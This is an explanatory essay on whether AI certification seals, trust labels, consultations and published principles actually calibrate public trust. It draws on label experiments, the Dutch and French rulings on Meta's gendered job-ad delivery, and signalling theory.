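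There is good evidence that having a say makes a procedure seem fairer, but almost none on how it affects the calibration of trust. This gap matters because people who think a procedure was fair may be less likely to challenge a wrong result. Suppose an algorithm refuses 100 applications for a benefit, 20 of them wrongly. Without a hearing, 12 of the 20 people wrongly refused appeal and win, and the other eight never get the money they were owed. Of the 80 people rightly refused, 32 appeal and lose.

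Now suppose the agency adds a hearing that has no effect on the decisions but makes everyone a quarter less likely to appeal. Only nine of the people wrongly refused appeal, so 11 go without their money instead of eight. Total appeals fall from 44 to 33, which the agency could mistake for a sign that its decisions have improved.

If the hearing also brings out facts that correct half of the wrong refusals, 10 remain. At the same reduced rate of appeals, four or five of those people appeal successfully, and only five or six are still wrongly refused. Applicants might rate both hearings as equally fair, because they can't see how many mistakes either one corrected.

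## Seals, labels and statements of principle

Most people who use an AI system never get a hearing or read about a consultation. But they may see a website badge, which takes a second to read and suggests that somebody has checked the system for them. The badge's value depends on who checked the system and what they looked at.

### What a seal can cover

According to CSIRO's *RAI Certification*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, a certificate can apply to an AI system, one of its components, the process of developing it, or the developer, operator or organisation behind it. The criteria can be legal requirements or voluntary ethical principles.

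Three medical chatbots could therefore carry similar badges for different reasons. One company had outside doctors test the chatbot's answers, another passed an inspection of its record-keeping, and another signed a pledge to put patients first. Only the test is direct evidence of how often the answers are right. Good record-keeping may lead to better answers, and a company that breaks a public pledge may face consequences, but users have to guess how strong these effects are. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps*, a working group on AI certification wants joint certificates that cover both a company's management system and its product.

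In a German study with 203 participants, the choice of certifying organisation affected perceived trustworthiness more than any other feature of a certificate. Codes of conduct and certificates that companies issued to themselves made almost no difference. For high-risk uses, participants trusted certificates for the AI application more than certificates for the company's processes. These responses are sensible, but the study showed participants these features, while a visitor to a website may see only a logo.

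Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, studied reactions to a real seal, the Swiss Digital Trust Label. A company that wants the label requests an audit against 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Outside auditors write a report, a separate committee checks it, and the company must fix any failings. The label then lasts three years, with two more audits during that period. The process is demanding, but the reliability criteria include such things as keeping the service running, which a chatbot could do while still giving bad advice.

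### What people think a seal means

Scharowski and colleagues asked 12 people in Switzerland whether the label's definitions matched what they expected. Eleven said yes for security and eight for reliability. Only two had expected what the label calls fair user interaction, which includes equal treatment and a ban on using people's data to charge them different prices. Some noticed that the label didn't cover accuracy and worried that it could lead to "blind trust".

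In the accompanying survey of 302 Swiss adults, 55 percent agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI, but 71 percent said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if the AI had the label. So at least 15 percent said the label would make them more likely to accept a decision, even though they did not agree that it addressed their concerns.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found a similar mismatch. Participants understood seals for verification the least, even though they wanted verification most.

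A study by Gaballah, Cetinkaya and colleagues, described by the German research centre RC Trust (2026), examined how experts and lay people interpret AI certification. According to a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, both groups wanted mandatory certification for high-risk systems, with frequent checks and tests in real conditions. The experts added that certifiers of medical AI should test the doctor and the AI together. Even an accurate system can do harm if doctors accept its few errors, and a joint test could reveal this overreliance, which a test of the AI alone would miss.

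Many people would also struggle to recognise a fake. In a survey of 1,560 British adults for Amtivo's *Britain's trust problem*, 32 percent thought they recognised at least one of three trust marks that the company had invented, and 72 percent had never checked whether a trust mark was genuine or wouldn't know how to. Amtivo sells certification, so it benefits if people worry about fakes. Also, people who think they recognise a mark don't necessarily trust it.

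### Whether seals raise trust

In the Swiss survey, each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. Then they read about the label, answered questions about it, and rated the same AI again, this time with the label.

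| | Without the label | With the label | Rise | Rise as a share of the distance to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes: trust | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 | 18% |
| High stakes: willingness to use | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 | 18% |
| Low stakes: trust | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 | 20% |
| Low stakes: willingness to use | 71.5 | 76.1 | 4.6 | 16% |

*Average ratings from 0 to 100. The last column is calculated from the others.*

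Scharowski and colleagues conclude that labels have a larger effect when the stakes are high. But ratings for high-stakes uses started lower, so they had more room to rise. The last column adjusts for this, and by that measure the label raised trust about as much at low stakes as at high stakes.

Some of the rise may also come from the survey itself. Nobody rated the AI twice without the label, and participants who had just answered several questions about a label's importance could easily guess what the researchers expected.

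This can't be the whole explanation, because *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) also found that labels raised trust, and its first experiment compared separate groups, with 128 participants, mostly young adults living in Germany, seeing an AI either with or without a label. Across three experiments, labels raised both trust in the AI's competence and a more emotional kind of trust, as well as people's intention to use the AI. Labels that listed principles of trustworthy AI had a stronger effect than plain ones.

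Wischnewski and colleagues' seals, by contrast, generally made no difference. They raised trust only among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal.

### Why the findings differ

Differences in stakes probably don't explain the disagreement, since labels raised trust at both high and low stakes in the Swiss survey and in de Almeida and colleagues' experiments. Differences in measurement are also an unlikely explanation, because all three teams asked people about their trust, and none of the main results depends on what people did with an AI's advice.

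The issuer is a better candidate explanation, given what Wischnewski and colleagues found and how much the certifying organisation mattered in the German study. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials labelled "expert-verified", also suggests that the issuer matters. Students trusted the label because it referred to someone they knew from tutorials, and the paper warns that a label from an unknown checker may carry less weight. Still, people who trust institutions may also be quicker to trust AI, so a link between these two kinds of trust doesn't prove that the issuer's reputation made the seal work.

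A seal's effect may also depend on how well people understand it. The Swiss participants had read an explanation of the label before they rated the AI again. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites an older study in which labels had no effect, perhaps because participants didn't know or understand them. It also describes a "trust tipping point", above which a label adds nothing because the system already seems trustworthy enough. The Swiss results don't fit this idea well, since trust in low-stakes AI started at 67 out of 100 and still rose.

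The most likely explanation is that a seal raises trust when people know what it means and respect whoever issued it. But these studies differ in many ways, so only an experiment that separately varied the issuer and what people are told about the seal could confirm this.

A more basic gap is that none of these surveys and experiments compared labelled systems that worked well with labelled systems that didn't. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, distinguished trusting a label from trusting the AI that carries it, and calibration requires both kinds of trust to be deserved.

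### Red, yellow and green

A seal that a product either has or lacks gives people little information, but a label with several levels could help them compare products. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 German-speaking adults fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with a red, yellow or green light, or with no label. The light supposedly reflected how well each product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI.

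Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose as the label went from red to green, and people were willing to pay more for products with better labels. Advertising slogans had no effect on trust. Participants who trusted AI more in general reacted more strongly to the colours, with more trust in green products and less in red ones.

Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random and did not tell participants how the seven criteria were combined or what the thresholds were. Participants had little other information, so relying on the colours was reasonable. But a careless grading would have affected their trust just as much as a careful one.

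Participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow label. If labels are voluntary, a company that expects a red label would therefore do better to have none. This is one way that letting companies choose whether to seek a seal can make its absence misleading.

De Almeida and colleagues found that seeing a labelled AI lowered trust in unlabelled ones. That is a useful correction if unlabelled systems are worse, but it produces undertrust if a small company has a good system and can't afford the audit. Pfeuffer's participants saw products with and without labels in the same session, so this effect may have lowered their ratings of the unlabelled ones.

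### When a certified system makes mistakes

Only one of the experiments on AI seals followed people from their first impression of a certified system to their experience of using it. Wischnewski, Scharmann, Ridder and Krämer had 644 people use an AI to identify bacterial infestations, varying whether the AI had a certificate and how reliable it was. The consultancy OwnYourAI summarizes the paper's main results in *Certified But Imperfect*.

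Before using the AI, participants trusted the certified version about 11 percent more than the uncertified one (average ratings of 3.53 and 3.19) and were about 5 percent less vigilant towards it (3.67 and 3.87).

The extra trust would be reasonable if certified systems make fewer errors. Lower vigilance is riskier, because even a very good system makes some mistakes.

After people had used the AI, the certificate no longer directly affected their trust or vigilance, and the system's reliability was the strongest predictor of both. This is encouraging because it suggests that a seal can't sustain trust in a weak system for long once users see how it performs.

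But users have to be able to see it, and the students in Jones and colleagues' study could not do so without feedback. A certificate on a chatbot that gives career advice might therefore keep raising trust for years.

The certificate still had an indirect effect on trust, through disappointment. When a system performed badly, it fell further short of people's expectations if it was certified, and a larger shortfall was associated with lower trust. RC Trust, where some of the researchers work, concludes that certificates raise expectations beyond what they can guarantee. A company with an unreliable system might end up less trusted than if it had never sought a certificate.

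Whether people are right to react this way depends on what the certificate covers. If the certifiers vouched for the system's accuracy, frequent errors are a good reason to doubt both the system and the certifiers. If they examined only data protection, the errors are no evidence that they did their job badly, and users who stopped trusting the certificate would lose useful information about how the company handles their data.

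### Did the certificate improve reliance?

OwnYourAI also reports that certification supported appropriate reliance, measured as relative AI reliance (RAIR), especially when the AI was unreliable. With a certificate, participants followed the unreliable AI's correct advice more often.

This could be a benefit, since people who have seen an AI fail may start rejecting its good advice too. But RAIR means little without its counterpart, relative self-reliance (RSR), for which OwnYourAI reports no result. Suppose, for example, people disagree with an AI in 100 cases and each side is right in half of them.

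| | No certificate | Certificate, more acceptance of everything | Certificate, more acceptance of right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's right answer, of 50 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Kept their own right answer, of 50 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| RAIR | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| RSR | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Correct final answers, of 100 | 50 | 50 | 60 |

RAIR rises from 0.4 to 0.6 in both of the last two columns, but people make better decisions only in the final one. A certificate would be unlikely to improve decisions by itself, because it applies equally to the AI's right and wrong answers. It could do so if it persuaded people to take the advice seriously enough to examine it, but lower vigilance before use makes that less likely.

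### Ratings and behaviour

Most research on seals measures only what people say, which may not match what they do. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* considers both what people say and what they do when software invests their money. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. The question in the paper's full title is whether such verification is "irrelevant for subjective end-user trust, yet decisive for investment behavior". If so, a questionnaire would miss the effect that matters most to the investor. The paper also cites survey data in which about 71 percent of investors with experience of robo-advisors called certification or similar credentials very important when choosing a financial adviser, though their answers may not match how they invest.

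Labels can also change ratings without changing behaviour much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with an AI that agreed with them too readily. They saw no label, a notice that they were talking to an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy.

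The two warnings about sycophancy lowered trust in the AI's morality by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. People also said they were slightly less likely to use it again. But the warnings had little effect on how much the AI influenced them, and people felt just as understood and cared for as they did without a warning. The plain notice had no detectable effect on how people saw the AI.

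These warnings accurately described the behaviour that people were about to encounter, yet they gave little protection. People may react differently to a seal, which is good news about a system, than to a warning. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a nine-point rise in stated trust means people will follow a certified AI's advice more often.

### "Trustworthy" or "reliable"

Companies and governments also publish principles for "trustworthy AI", often without a certificate. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) tested whether the word "trustworthy" changes how people see the technology. The 478 participants read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, attributed to experts, and then judged three stories about AI that helps drivers plan, park or steer. Each story was the same for both groups except for words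 such as "trustworthy" and "reliable".

The wording made no detectable difference to how much participants blamed the AI, how accountable they held it, or how confident they would feel driving or learning to drive with it. On a five-point scale, confidence in driving averaged 3.42 in the "trustworthy" group and 3.50 in the "reliable" group.

People in the "trustworthy" group had about 1.6 times the odds of giving a higher rating to the statement that automotive AI technologies "care about our well-being". The wording had no detectable effect on ratings of the AI's competence or integrity, or on people's intention to use it. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, it raised perceived benevolence without raising perceived ability.

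Participants in the "trustworthy" group also expected the technology to be easier to learn. But this result only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers tested eight such questions. The result for benevolence is much less likely to be due to chance.

Participants may partly have been repeating the guidelines for trustworthy AI they had just read, which said that such AI "should care about ethical norms". That would still be a problem for calibration, because participants were rating what automotive AI is like, and the guidelines describe what AI should be like. A company's statement of principles could cause the same confusion. Dorsch and Deroy suggest that companies should talk about reliability instead, since people can measure it and nothing in the results suggests that talking about it would reduce acceptance.

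Every group in the experiment read a set of guidelines, so the results can't show whether both versions raised or lowered trust compared with no statement.

### Suspicion of seals

A seal that people doubt can do more harm than no seal. Web seals are badges that websites display to show that they are safe or follow certain rules. In an online experiment with 757 participants, people were more sceptical of a web seal when it seemed unreliable or the authority behind it lacked credibility. This scepticism made them mistrust the provider and feel less protected.

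The link arose partly because participants inferred that the provider was trying to manipulate them. They took the badge as evidence against the provider's benevolence and integrity, the qualities it was meant to show.

A seal can become unreliable without anyone intending to deceive. *Verified, not generated* points out that AI can produce course materials at almost no cost, while the time needed to check them grows with their number. An overworked tutor may start to skim, and an update to the model may introduce new kinds of errors, but the label stays the same. The paper recommends recording what was checked, by whom and when. This would also help with AI products, since a company may change its model several times while a three-year certificate is valid.

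Honest companies can suffer from other companies' bad seals. Suppose one company passes a demanding audit while a competitor designs its own badge and awards it to itself. If a customer can't tell the badges apart and has been let down by the competitor, they have some reason to doubt both. One of Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees described a milder version of this problem with organic food, which had about 20 labels that consumers could hardly keep track of. She relied on the one Swiss label that had become well established. A new AI seal has no such reputation yet, so even a company that has earned it may have to persuade customers that the seal is worth something.

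## How signs of consideration can hide weak safeguards

Customers have good reason to be cautious about seals and statements, because even an accurate one can mislead them about how safe a system is. A safeguard is a measure that actually lowers the chance or size of a harm, such as a test that catches dangerous answers before release. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) describes companies that promote responsible AI without any controls behind it, a practice usually called ethics washing. Its example is a company that publishes an ethics pledge but has no policy, ethics board or audits.

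Unlike that example, where the sign has nothing behind it, the cases below usually involve something real, but it does little about the harm people are worried about. A company may consult people who have no power to change its plans, restrict one part of a system when the harm arises in another, explain a decision without giving the real reason, or talk about safety without committing to anything.

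### Consultation without power

Guidance on AI often recommends consultation to give outsiders some power over what companies build. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, United Nations bodies and campaign groups. Of these organisations, 26 recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance decision-making power, 22 to anticipate risks better, and 16 to increase public understanding and trust.

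The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, mostly about one specific system, and interviewed ten of them. The most common reasons for involving stakeholders were to understand their needs (58 percent) and their concerns (52 percent). Only 11 percent wanted to give a say to the people their system affected.

The people consulted were mostly users and experts. While 28 percent of respondents said their system affected the general public, only 4 percent had involved the public. At most, then, about one in seven respondents whose system affected the public had consulted the public. Similarly, 32 percent said their system affected people who didn't use it, and 11 percent had involved such people.

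Consultation also tended to come late. The usual methods were prototype testing (42 percent) and usability testing (41 percent), which normally happen after the company has decided what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose together with its users or other affected people. A hospital that consults patients this late might let them reword a chatbot's warnings but not ask whether they want a chatbot to replace the nurse who answers the phone.

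Some interviewees described pressure to get convenient results. One said they were expected to "try and get the answers that we want". The same person had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management was interested only in the possible damage to the company's reputation.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Most respondents came from an online survey platform, and the sample was largely male and British. The researchers advertised the survey as about stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who cared about the subject, and the rest of the industry may involve stakeholders less. Kallina and colleagues report that teams were no more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. But only about five respondents had involved the public, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

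Academic projects show a similar pattern, even those described as participatory. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues examined 80 papers on participatory AI and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most projects asked stakeholders about particular details and left the main design decisions to the researchers. Many also used stand-ins for stakeholders. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes one project in which teachers helped to design an educational AI by imagining that they were children.

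### Participation washing

Critics call it participation washing when an organisation presents a consultation that changed little or nothing as shared influence. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for efforts that are mislabelled as participation, badly carried out, or used to enlist participants' voices for aims somebody else has already chosen. The worry is much older than AI. The paper quotes Sherry Arnstein, who ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder by how much power citizens had. She wrote that participation without a redistribution of power "allows the powerholders to claim that all sides were considered" while only some of them benefit.

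Birhane and colleagues suggest judging a project by four attributes:

- reciprocity, or what participants get in return;
- reflexivity, or whether the organisers examine their own assumptions and position;
- empowerment, or how much power participants gain;
- duration, or how long their involvement lasts.

The number of participants can be a poor guide to whether they were consulted. To build ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images used to train and test AI, researchers paid more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries to check what the pictures showed. It would be true to say that people from 167 countries helped create ImageNet, but this wouldn't show whether anyone had asked for their views. Sloane and colleagues, whose work Delgado and colleagues summarise, distinguish participation as work, participation as consultation and participation as justice. A reader who sees only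 the word "participation" can't tell which of these took place.

Participation washing also differs from pseudo voice, which depends on whether the decision-maker ever intended to listen. A team could listen carefully, fail to change anything, and then commit participation washing by issuing a press release that exaggerates what participants achieved. Kallina and colleagues did not compare companies' consultations with their public claims about them, so the survey shows that many companies are in a position to exaggerate, but not how many do.

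### Sincere consultation and useful user research

People who run weak consultations are often sincere. The researchers and practitioners interviewed for the 2021 paper felt torn because they wanted to empower people but had too little time and money to do it. One called full participation "an absurd argument", because participants who joined in every decision would have no time left for their own lives. Legislation required some public-sector teams to use AI for risk assessment, so they could ask people how to use it but couldn't open the main question of whether to use it at all.

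Kallina and colleagues' survey also gives little support to the idea that companies consult people mainly for show. Only 14 percent of respondents gave increasing public trust as a reason for consulting people, and most wanted to make a product people would use. Respondents may understate motives that sound cynical, but a team that tests prototypes with users usually has a commercial reason to learn from them.

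Such research can make a system safer. If patients who test a medical chatbot misread "take two tablets twice a day", the company can fix the wording before anyone is hurt. Kallina and colleagues accept this, and rate current practice as making a medium contribution to anticipating risks, though only for a limited range of people. This limit matters most when the customers are not the people at risk. Employers who buy software to screen job applications can say whether it saves time, but the research leaves out the applicants the software wrongly rejects.

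A line such as "developed with our users" can be good evidence that a chatbot is easy to use, but it is little evidence that the chatbot protects people it might harm indirectly. A reader who takes it as evidence of both will trust the system too much.

### Facebook's job advertisements

Two rulings on Facebook show how a company can truthfully describe a restriction that fails to prevent the harm. An advertiser first chooses the audience for an ad, and Facebook's delivery algorithm then decides which members of that audience see it. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* describes the algorithm's selection as a second round of targeting that takes place without the advertiser's knowledge.

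Meta, which owns Facebook, restricts the first step. In a statement quoted by MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, the company said that it did not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender, and that it worked with academics, human rights groups and others on algorithmic fairness. The statement combined a real rule with a sign of consideration, and a reader could easily conclude from it that men and women had an equal chance of seeing a job advertisement.

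The campaign group Global Witness tested this by placing advertisements for real jobs without targeting them by gender. In a test that it took to British regulators, men made up 96 percent of the people who saw an advertisement for mechanics and 75 percent of those who saw one for pilots. Women made up 95 percent of those who saw one for nursery nurses and 77 percent for psychologists. Global Witness ran further tests in 2022 and 2023 in several countries, including France and the Netherlands. According to MediaLaws, men saw 90.9 percent of the advertisements for stereotypically male jobs, and women saw 78.6 percent of those for stereotypically female ones.

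An algorithm can produce such a skew from much smaller differences in behaviour. Suppose 3 percent of men and 2 percent of women click on an advertisement for mechanics when they see it. If equal numbers of men and women saw it, women would make up 40 percent of those who clicked. But an algorithm that used only gender to maximise clicks would show it only to men until it ran out of men to show it to. Real algorithms use much more information, so the skew is less extreme, but a rule that stops advertisers from selecting men does not reduce it.

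The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. The complainants' lawyers summarise the reasoning in Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in* prohibited indirect gender discrimination:

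1. Showing job advertisements is a service, so Dutch equal treatment law applies to it.
2. Global Witness's tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to refute.
3. Meta failed to refute it. CNN quotes the ruling as saying that Meta had acknowledged that gender data could be part of the algorithm, and had not refuted that this could promote stereotyping.
4. Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract any it found, and had not shown that it did so.

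The last step matters most for judging safeguards. The institute did not accept the limits on advertisers as a substitute for evidence about what the algorithm did.

On 10 October 2025, France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, similarly found that the system treated users differently because of their gender, which amounted to indirect discrimination. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that Meta rejected the ruling.

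The algorithm learns from what people click, so the jobs it shows them may partly reflect their interests. But a woman who would like to be a mechanic can't click on an advertisement she never sees, and the algorithm may then treat the lack of clicks as further evidence that women aren't interested.

Blasco-Arcas and Lee (2026), in *Sceptical by design*, argue that Meta's controls were real but aimed at the wrong layer of the system. This fits the rulings well. But they go too far in claiming that the delivery algorithm "sat outside every actor's question set". Global Witness and AlgorithmWatch had both tested delivery. As MediaLaws notes, Meta had already agreed in the United States to develop a new system to address discrimination in how its algorithm delivered housing advertisements, so the company knew that limiting advertisers might not be enough.

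### Advertised protections for teenagers

Meta's Instagram offers accounts with protections for teenagers. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a report by the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar with university researchers and child-safety groups, examined whether 47 advertised safety features worked. The testers judged that only eight worked fully as described, nine were helpful but limited, and 30 were ineffective or no longer available.

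Meta said the report misrepresented how the tools worked, and that teenagers with these accounts saw less sensitive content and had less unwanted contact.

Both sides could be partly right, because they measured different things. The testers checked whether each feature did what Meta said it would, while Meta pointed to teenagers' overall experience. A few effective features could make teenagers safer on average even if most of the others failed. Counting features also gives a minor setting as much weight as one that blocks messages from strangers. The child-safety groups campaign for stricter rules, which gives them an interest in finding failures, just as Meta has an interest in denying them.

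But whether each feature works as described matters in itself for a parent's trust. The parent can see that the account has protections, but not what gets past them. A parent who believes a feature blocks harmful content may stop checking what their child sees. If the feature doesn't work, the child could end up less safe than if the parent had never heard of it.

### Explanations that leave out the real reason

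A company can also make a system look fairer than it is by explaining its decisions selectively. In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani built several explanations of the same bail-decision model and showed them to people with legal expertise. The model used race and gender, which such experts would normally consider unacceptable, but they were much more willing to trust it when the explanation left those out and mentioned factors they considered relevant.

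How can an explanation describe a model's decisions accurately but hide what drives them? Researchers often judge explanations by their fidelity, the share of cases in which the explanation predicts the model's decision:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{cases where the explanation predicts the model's decision}}{\text{all cases}}$$

Suppose a bank's model rejects every loan applicant born abroad and accepts everyone else. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 were born abroad, and 190 of those live in the same district. Another 20 applicants from that district were born in the country. The bank explains the rejections by saying that its model rejects applicants from that district.

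| Applicants | Number | Model's decision | Decision according to the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad, in the district | 190 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Born abroad, elsewhere | 10 | Refuse | Accept |
| Born locally, in the district | 20 | Accept | Refuse |
| Born locally, elsewhere | 780 | Accept | Accept |

The explanation matches the model's result in 970 of 1,000 cases, a fidelity of 97 percent, even though the model never uses anyone's address. The two differ only for the 30 people in the second and third rows, so an applicant who knows only their own result will almost certainly find that the explanation fits.

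Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately made their explanations misleading to show that it was possible. Explanations can also leave out an influence without anyone planning it, as the language models' final answers often did in Young's tests. Young's tests did not measure trust, and Lakkaraju and Bastani did not study chatbots, so it remains uncertain how much such omissions raise trust in a chatbot.

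More information from the same selective account doesn't solve this problem. Someone who reads three pages about how the bank weighs districts will probably feel better informed than someone who reads one sentence, but will be just as wrong about the model.

### OpenAI's public vocabulary

A company can also talk about responsibility in words that are hard to hold it to. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined how OpenAI used words such as "ethics", "safety" and "risk" in public between December 2015 and July 2025. They counted words for 75 concepts, used software to group related phrases, and read the texts that mentioned ethics to see how OpenAI used the term.

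Of 424 articles on OpenAI's website, 16 (3.8 percent) contained "ethics" or a related word, as did 31 of its 180 research publications (17.2 percent). In 2024, the website articles used words for safety 687 times, for risk 386 times and for ethics seven times. Mentions of ethics were usually brief. The article with the most mentions was about a new compliance officer and used the word only to describe his previous job at Uber. Of the 52 research articles OpenAI had filed under "Ethics & Safety", only seven used the word "ethics" in the main text.

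Wilfley and colleagues conclude that there was significant ethics washing. They argue that talking about safety favours technical staff and compliance, and pushes aside questions of justice and the communities AI affects.

The counts don't support such a strong conclusion. If ethics washing means talking about ethics without acting on it, a company that hardly mentions ethics is an odd example. The researchers answer that safety has replaced ethics as reassuring language. That may be so, but "safety" can also refer to a particular test with a published result, which is easier to check than a promise to act ethically. Dorsch and Deroy made a similar argument when they recommended talking about reliability instead of trustworthiness.

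Word counts can mislead in other ways too. "Policy" was very common in OpenAI's 2017 articles, but mainly because in machine learning the word means a system's rule for choosing actions. The researchers noticed this from the surrounding phrases. The yearly totals also depend on how much OpenAI published. The study covers only one company, so it can't show whether OpenAI's language was unusual.

The most important limit is that the researchers left comparing OpenAI's words with its practice to future work. The withdrawn GPT-4o update is better evidence of a gap between the two, because OpenAI's rules discouraged sycophancy but its release checks did not test for it. A word count would have included the rule but could not have shown that the test was missing.

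### Deception and honest mistakes

People can be misled whether or not anyone meant to mislead them. Lakkaraju and Bastani meant to mislead their participants. The teams that consulted too few people often had good intentions and small budgets. Meta's motives are harder to judge. Its experience with housing advertisements makes it less likely that it was unaware of the problem, but it could have believed its limits on advertisers were useful and worth mentioning.

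Users' trust in a safeguard can be just as miscalibrated when the company never tested it as when the company lied about it. If a parent thinks a feature blocks 90 percent of harmful messages and it really blocks 30 percent, the parent's trust is equally mistaken in both cases.

A company's intent still helps predict what it will do next. A company that made an honest mistake has reason to fix it once somebody points it out, while one that set out to mislead may only change its wording. How a company responds to a critical test is therefore better evidence of its intent than its original statement. A company may reject a test in good faith, since tests can be wrong, but it can then publish its own results.

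### When people can see the weakness

People don't let a reassuring feature override everything else they know. In *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) asked 2,143 people in the United Kingdom to choose between pairs of systems for deciding on visas or parking permits. The researchers randomly varied several features in the description of each system, such as how much of the decision a human made, how accurate the algorithm was, what the process cost and whether people could appeal, to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

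Human involvement had a small effect compared with accuracy and cost. For visas, and for parking permits where officials had little discretion, people preferred systems in which a human made 75 percent of the decision. For parking permits where officials had a lot of discretion, people preferred to limit the human share to 25 percent, possibly because they worried about officials playing favourites.

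Horvath and colleagues also tested whether human involvement made people more tolerant of a system's faults, and found little evidence that it did. The exception was parking permits with little official discretion, where people objected less to a high cost when a human made more of the decision. They may simply have been willing to pay for an official's time.

The accuracy figures in the experiment were 80, 90 and 99 percent. For 1,000 applications, that is 200 wrong decisions at the lowest level and 10 at the highest. People could see this difference, so they had little reason to judge the system by less direct signs. Real applicants rarely see an accuracy figure, so they may give more weight to whether a human was involved or the agency consulted the public.

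This suggests that signs of consideration hide a weakness mainly when people have no other way to see it. The experiment does not prove this, because every description included the accuracy figure. Researchers could test this directly by hiding the figure from half of the participants and checking whether human involvement then mattered more. Human involvement is different from consultation, and may be a real safeguard if the human catches errors. The survey also dates from December 2019, before chatbots were widely used, and its participants chose between imaginary systems.

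Learning that a company made a false claim about its use of AI may not always lower people's opinion of it. In Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla's *AI-washing* (2025), 401 Americans read about a fictional health insurer whose cover turned out to be worse than they had hoped. The insurer said either that it used AI or that it didn't, and participants then learned whether this was true. They thought worse of an insurer that had falsely denied using AI than of one that had truthfully denied it, and a feeling of betrayal helped to explain the difference. But when the insurer had claimed to use AI, whether the claim was true had no detectable effect on their opinion.

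A company that hides a weak safeguard is probably more like the insurer that hid its AI, since both conceal something customers might object to. If so, exposure could harm the company. But the participants in this experiment learned the truth on the next screen, whereas Facebook's users could learn how it delivered job advertisements only after somebody had placed some and counted who saw them.

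## What makes a sign of consideration informative

Most people can't test a company's safeguards the way Global Witness did, so they have to rely on signs. These signs are informative only if companies with strong safeguards give them more often than companies with weak ones.

### How far a sign should move belief

Suppose half of all AI developers have strong safeguards. A customer knows nothing about one developer except that it has published a report on its consultation with patients. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this developer's safeguards are strong is

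$$P(\text{strong} \mid \text{sign}) = \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{strong})\,P(\text{strong})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{strong})\,P(\text{strong}) + P(\text{sign} \mid \text{weak})\,P(\text{weak})}$$

A customer might start out thinking that a developer is equally likely to be strong or weak. If 90 percent of strong developers and 30 percent of weak ones publish such reports, seeing one should raise the customer's belief that the developer is strong from 50 to 75 percent (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15)). If 90 percent of both publish them, that belief should stay at 50 percent, however thorough the report looks.

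The absence of a report is also informative. In the first case, a developer without one has only a 12.5 percent chance of being strong, because 70 percent of weak developers publish no report, compared with 10 percent of strong ones.

How much a report raises belief that a developer is strong depends only on the ratio between the two rates. If 9 percent of strong developers and 3 percent of weak ones published reports, a report would still raise that belief to 75 percent. But few customers would see one, and the absence of a report would barely lower the belief, to 48 percent.

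Customers can see that a company has a badge, but they rarely know what share of careful or careless companies have one. They need some other reason to expect careful companies to have it more often. One possible reason is that the badge is harder or more expensive for careless companies to get.

### Signs that weak companies can't afford

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) applied this idea to employers who can't observe how able an applicant is. A degree can indicate ability even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able people find it harder to complete. For AI developers, the condition is

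$$\text{cost to strong developers} < \text{gain from the sign} < \text{cost to weak developers}$$

Suppose an audit seal brings in an extra $1 million in sales. A company whose chatbot is already good enough pays $200,000 for the audit and passes. A company with a poor chatbot would have to spend another $3 million fixing it first, so it doesn't apply. If the seal were worth $5 million, the second company would apply too. The seal would still indicate a good chatbot if that company spent the money on fixing it, but not if it found a cheaper way past the auditors.

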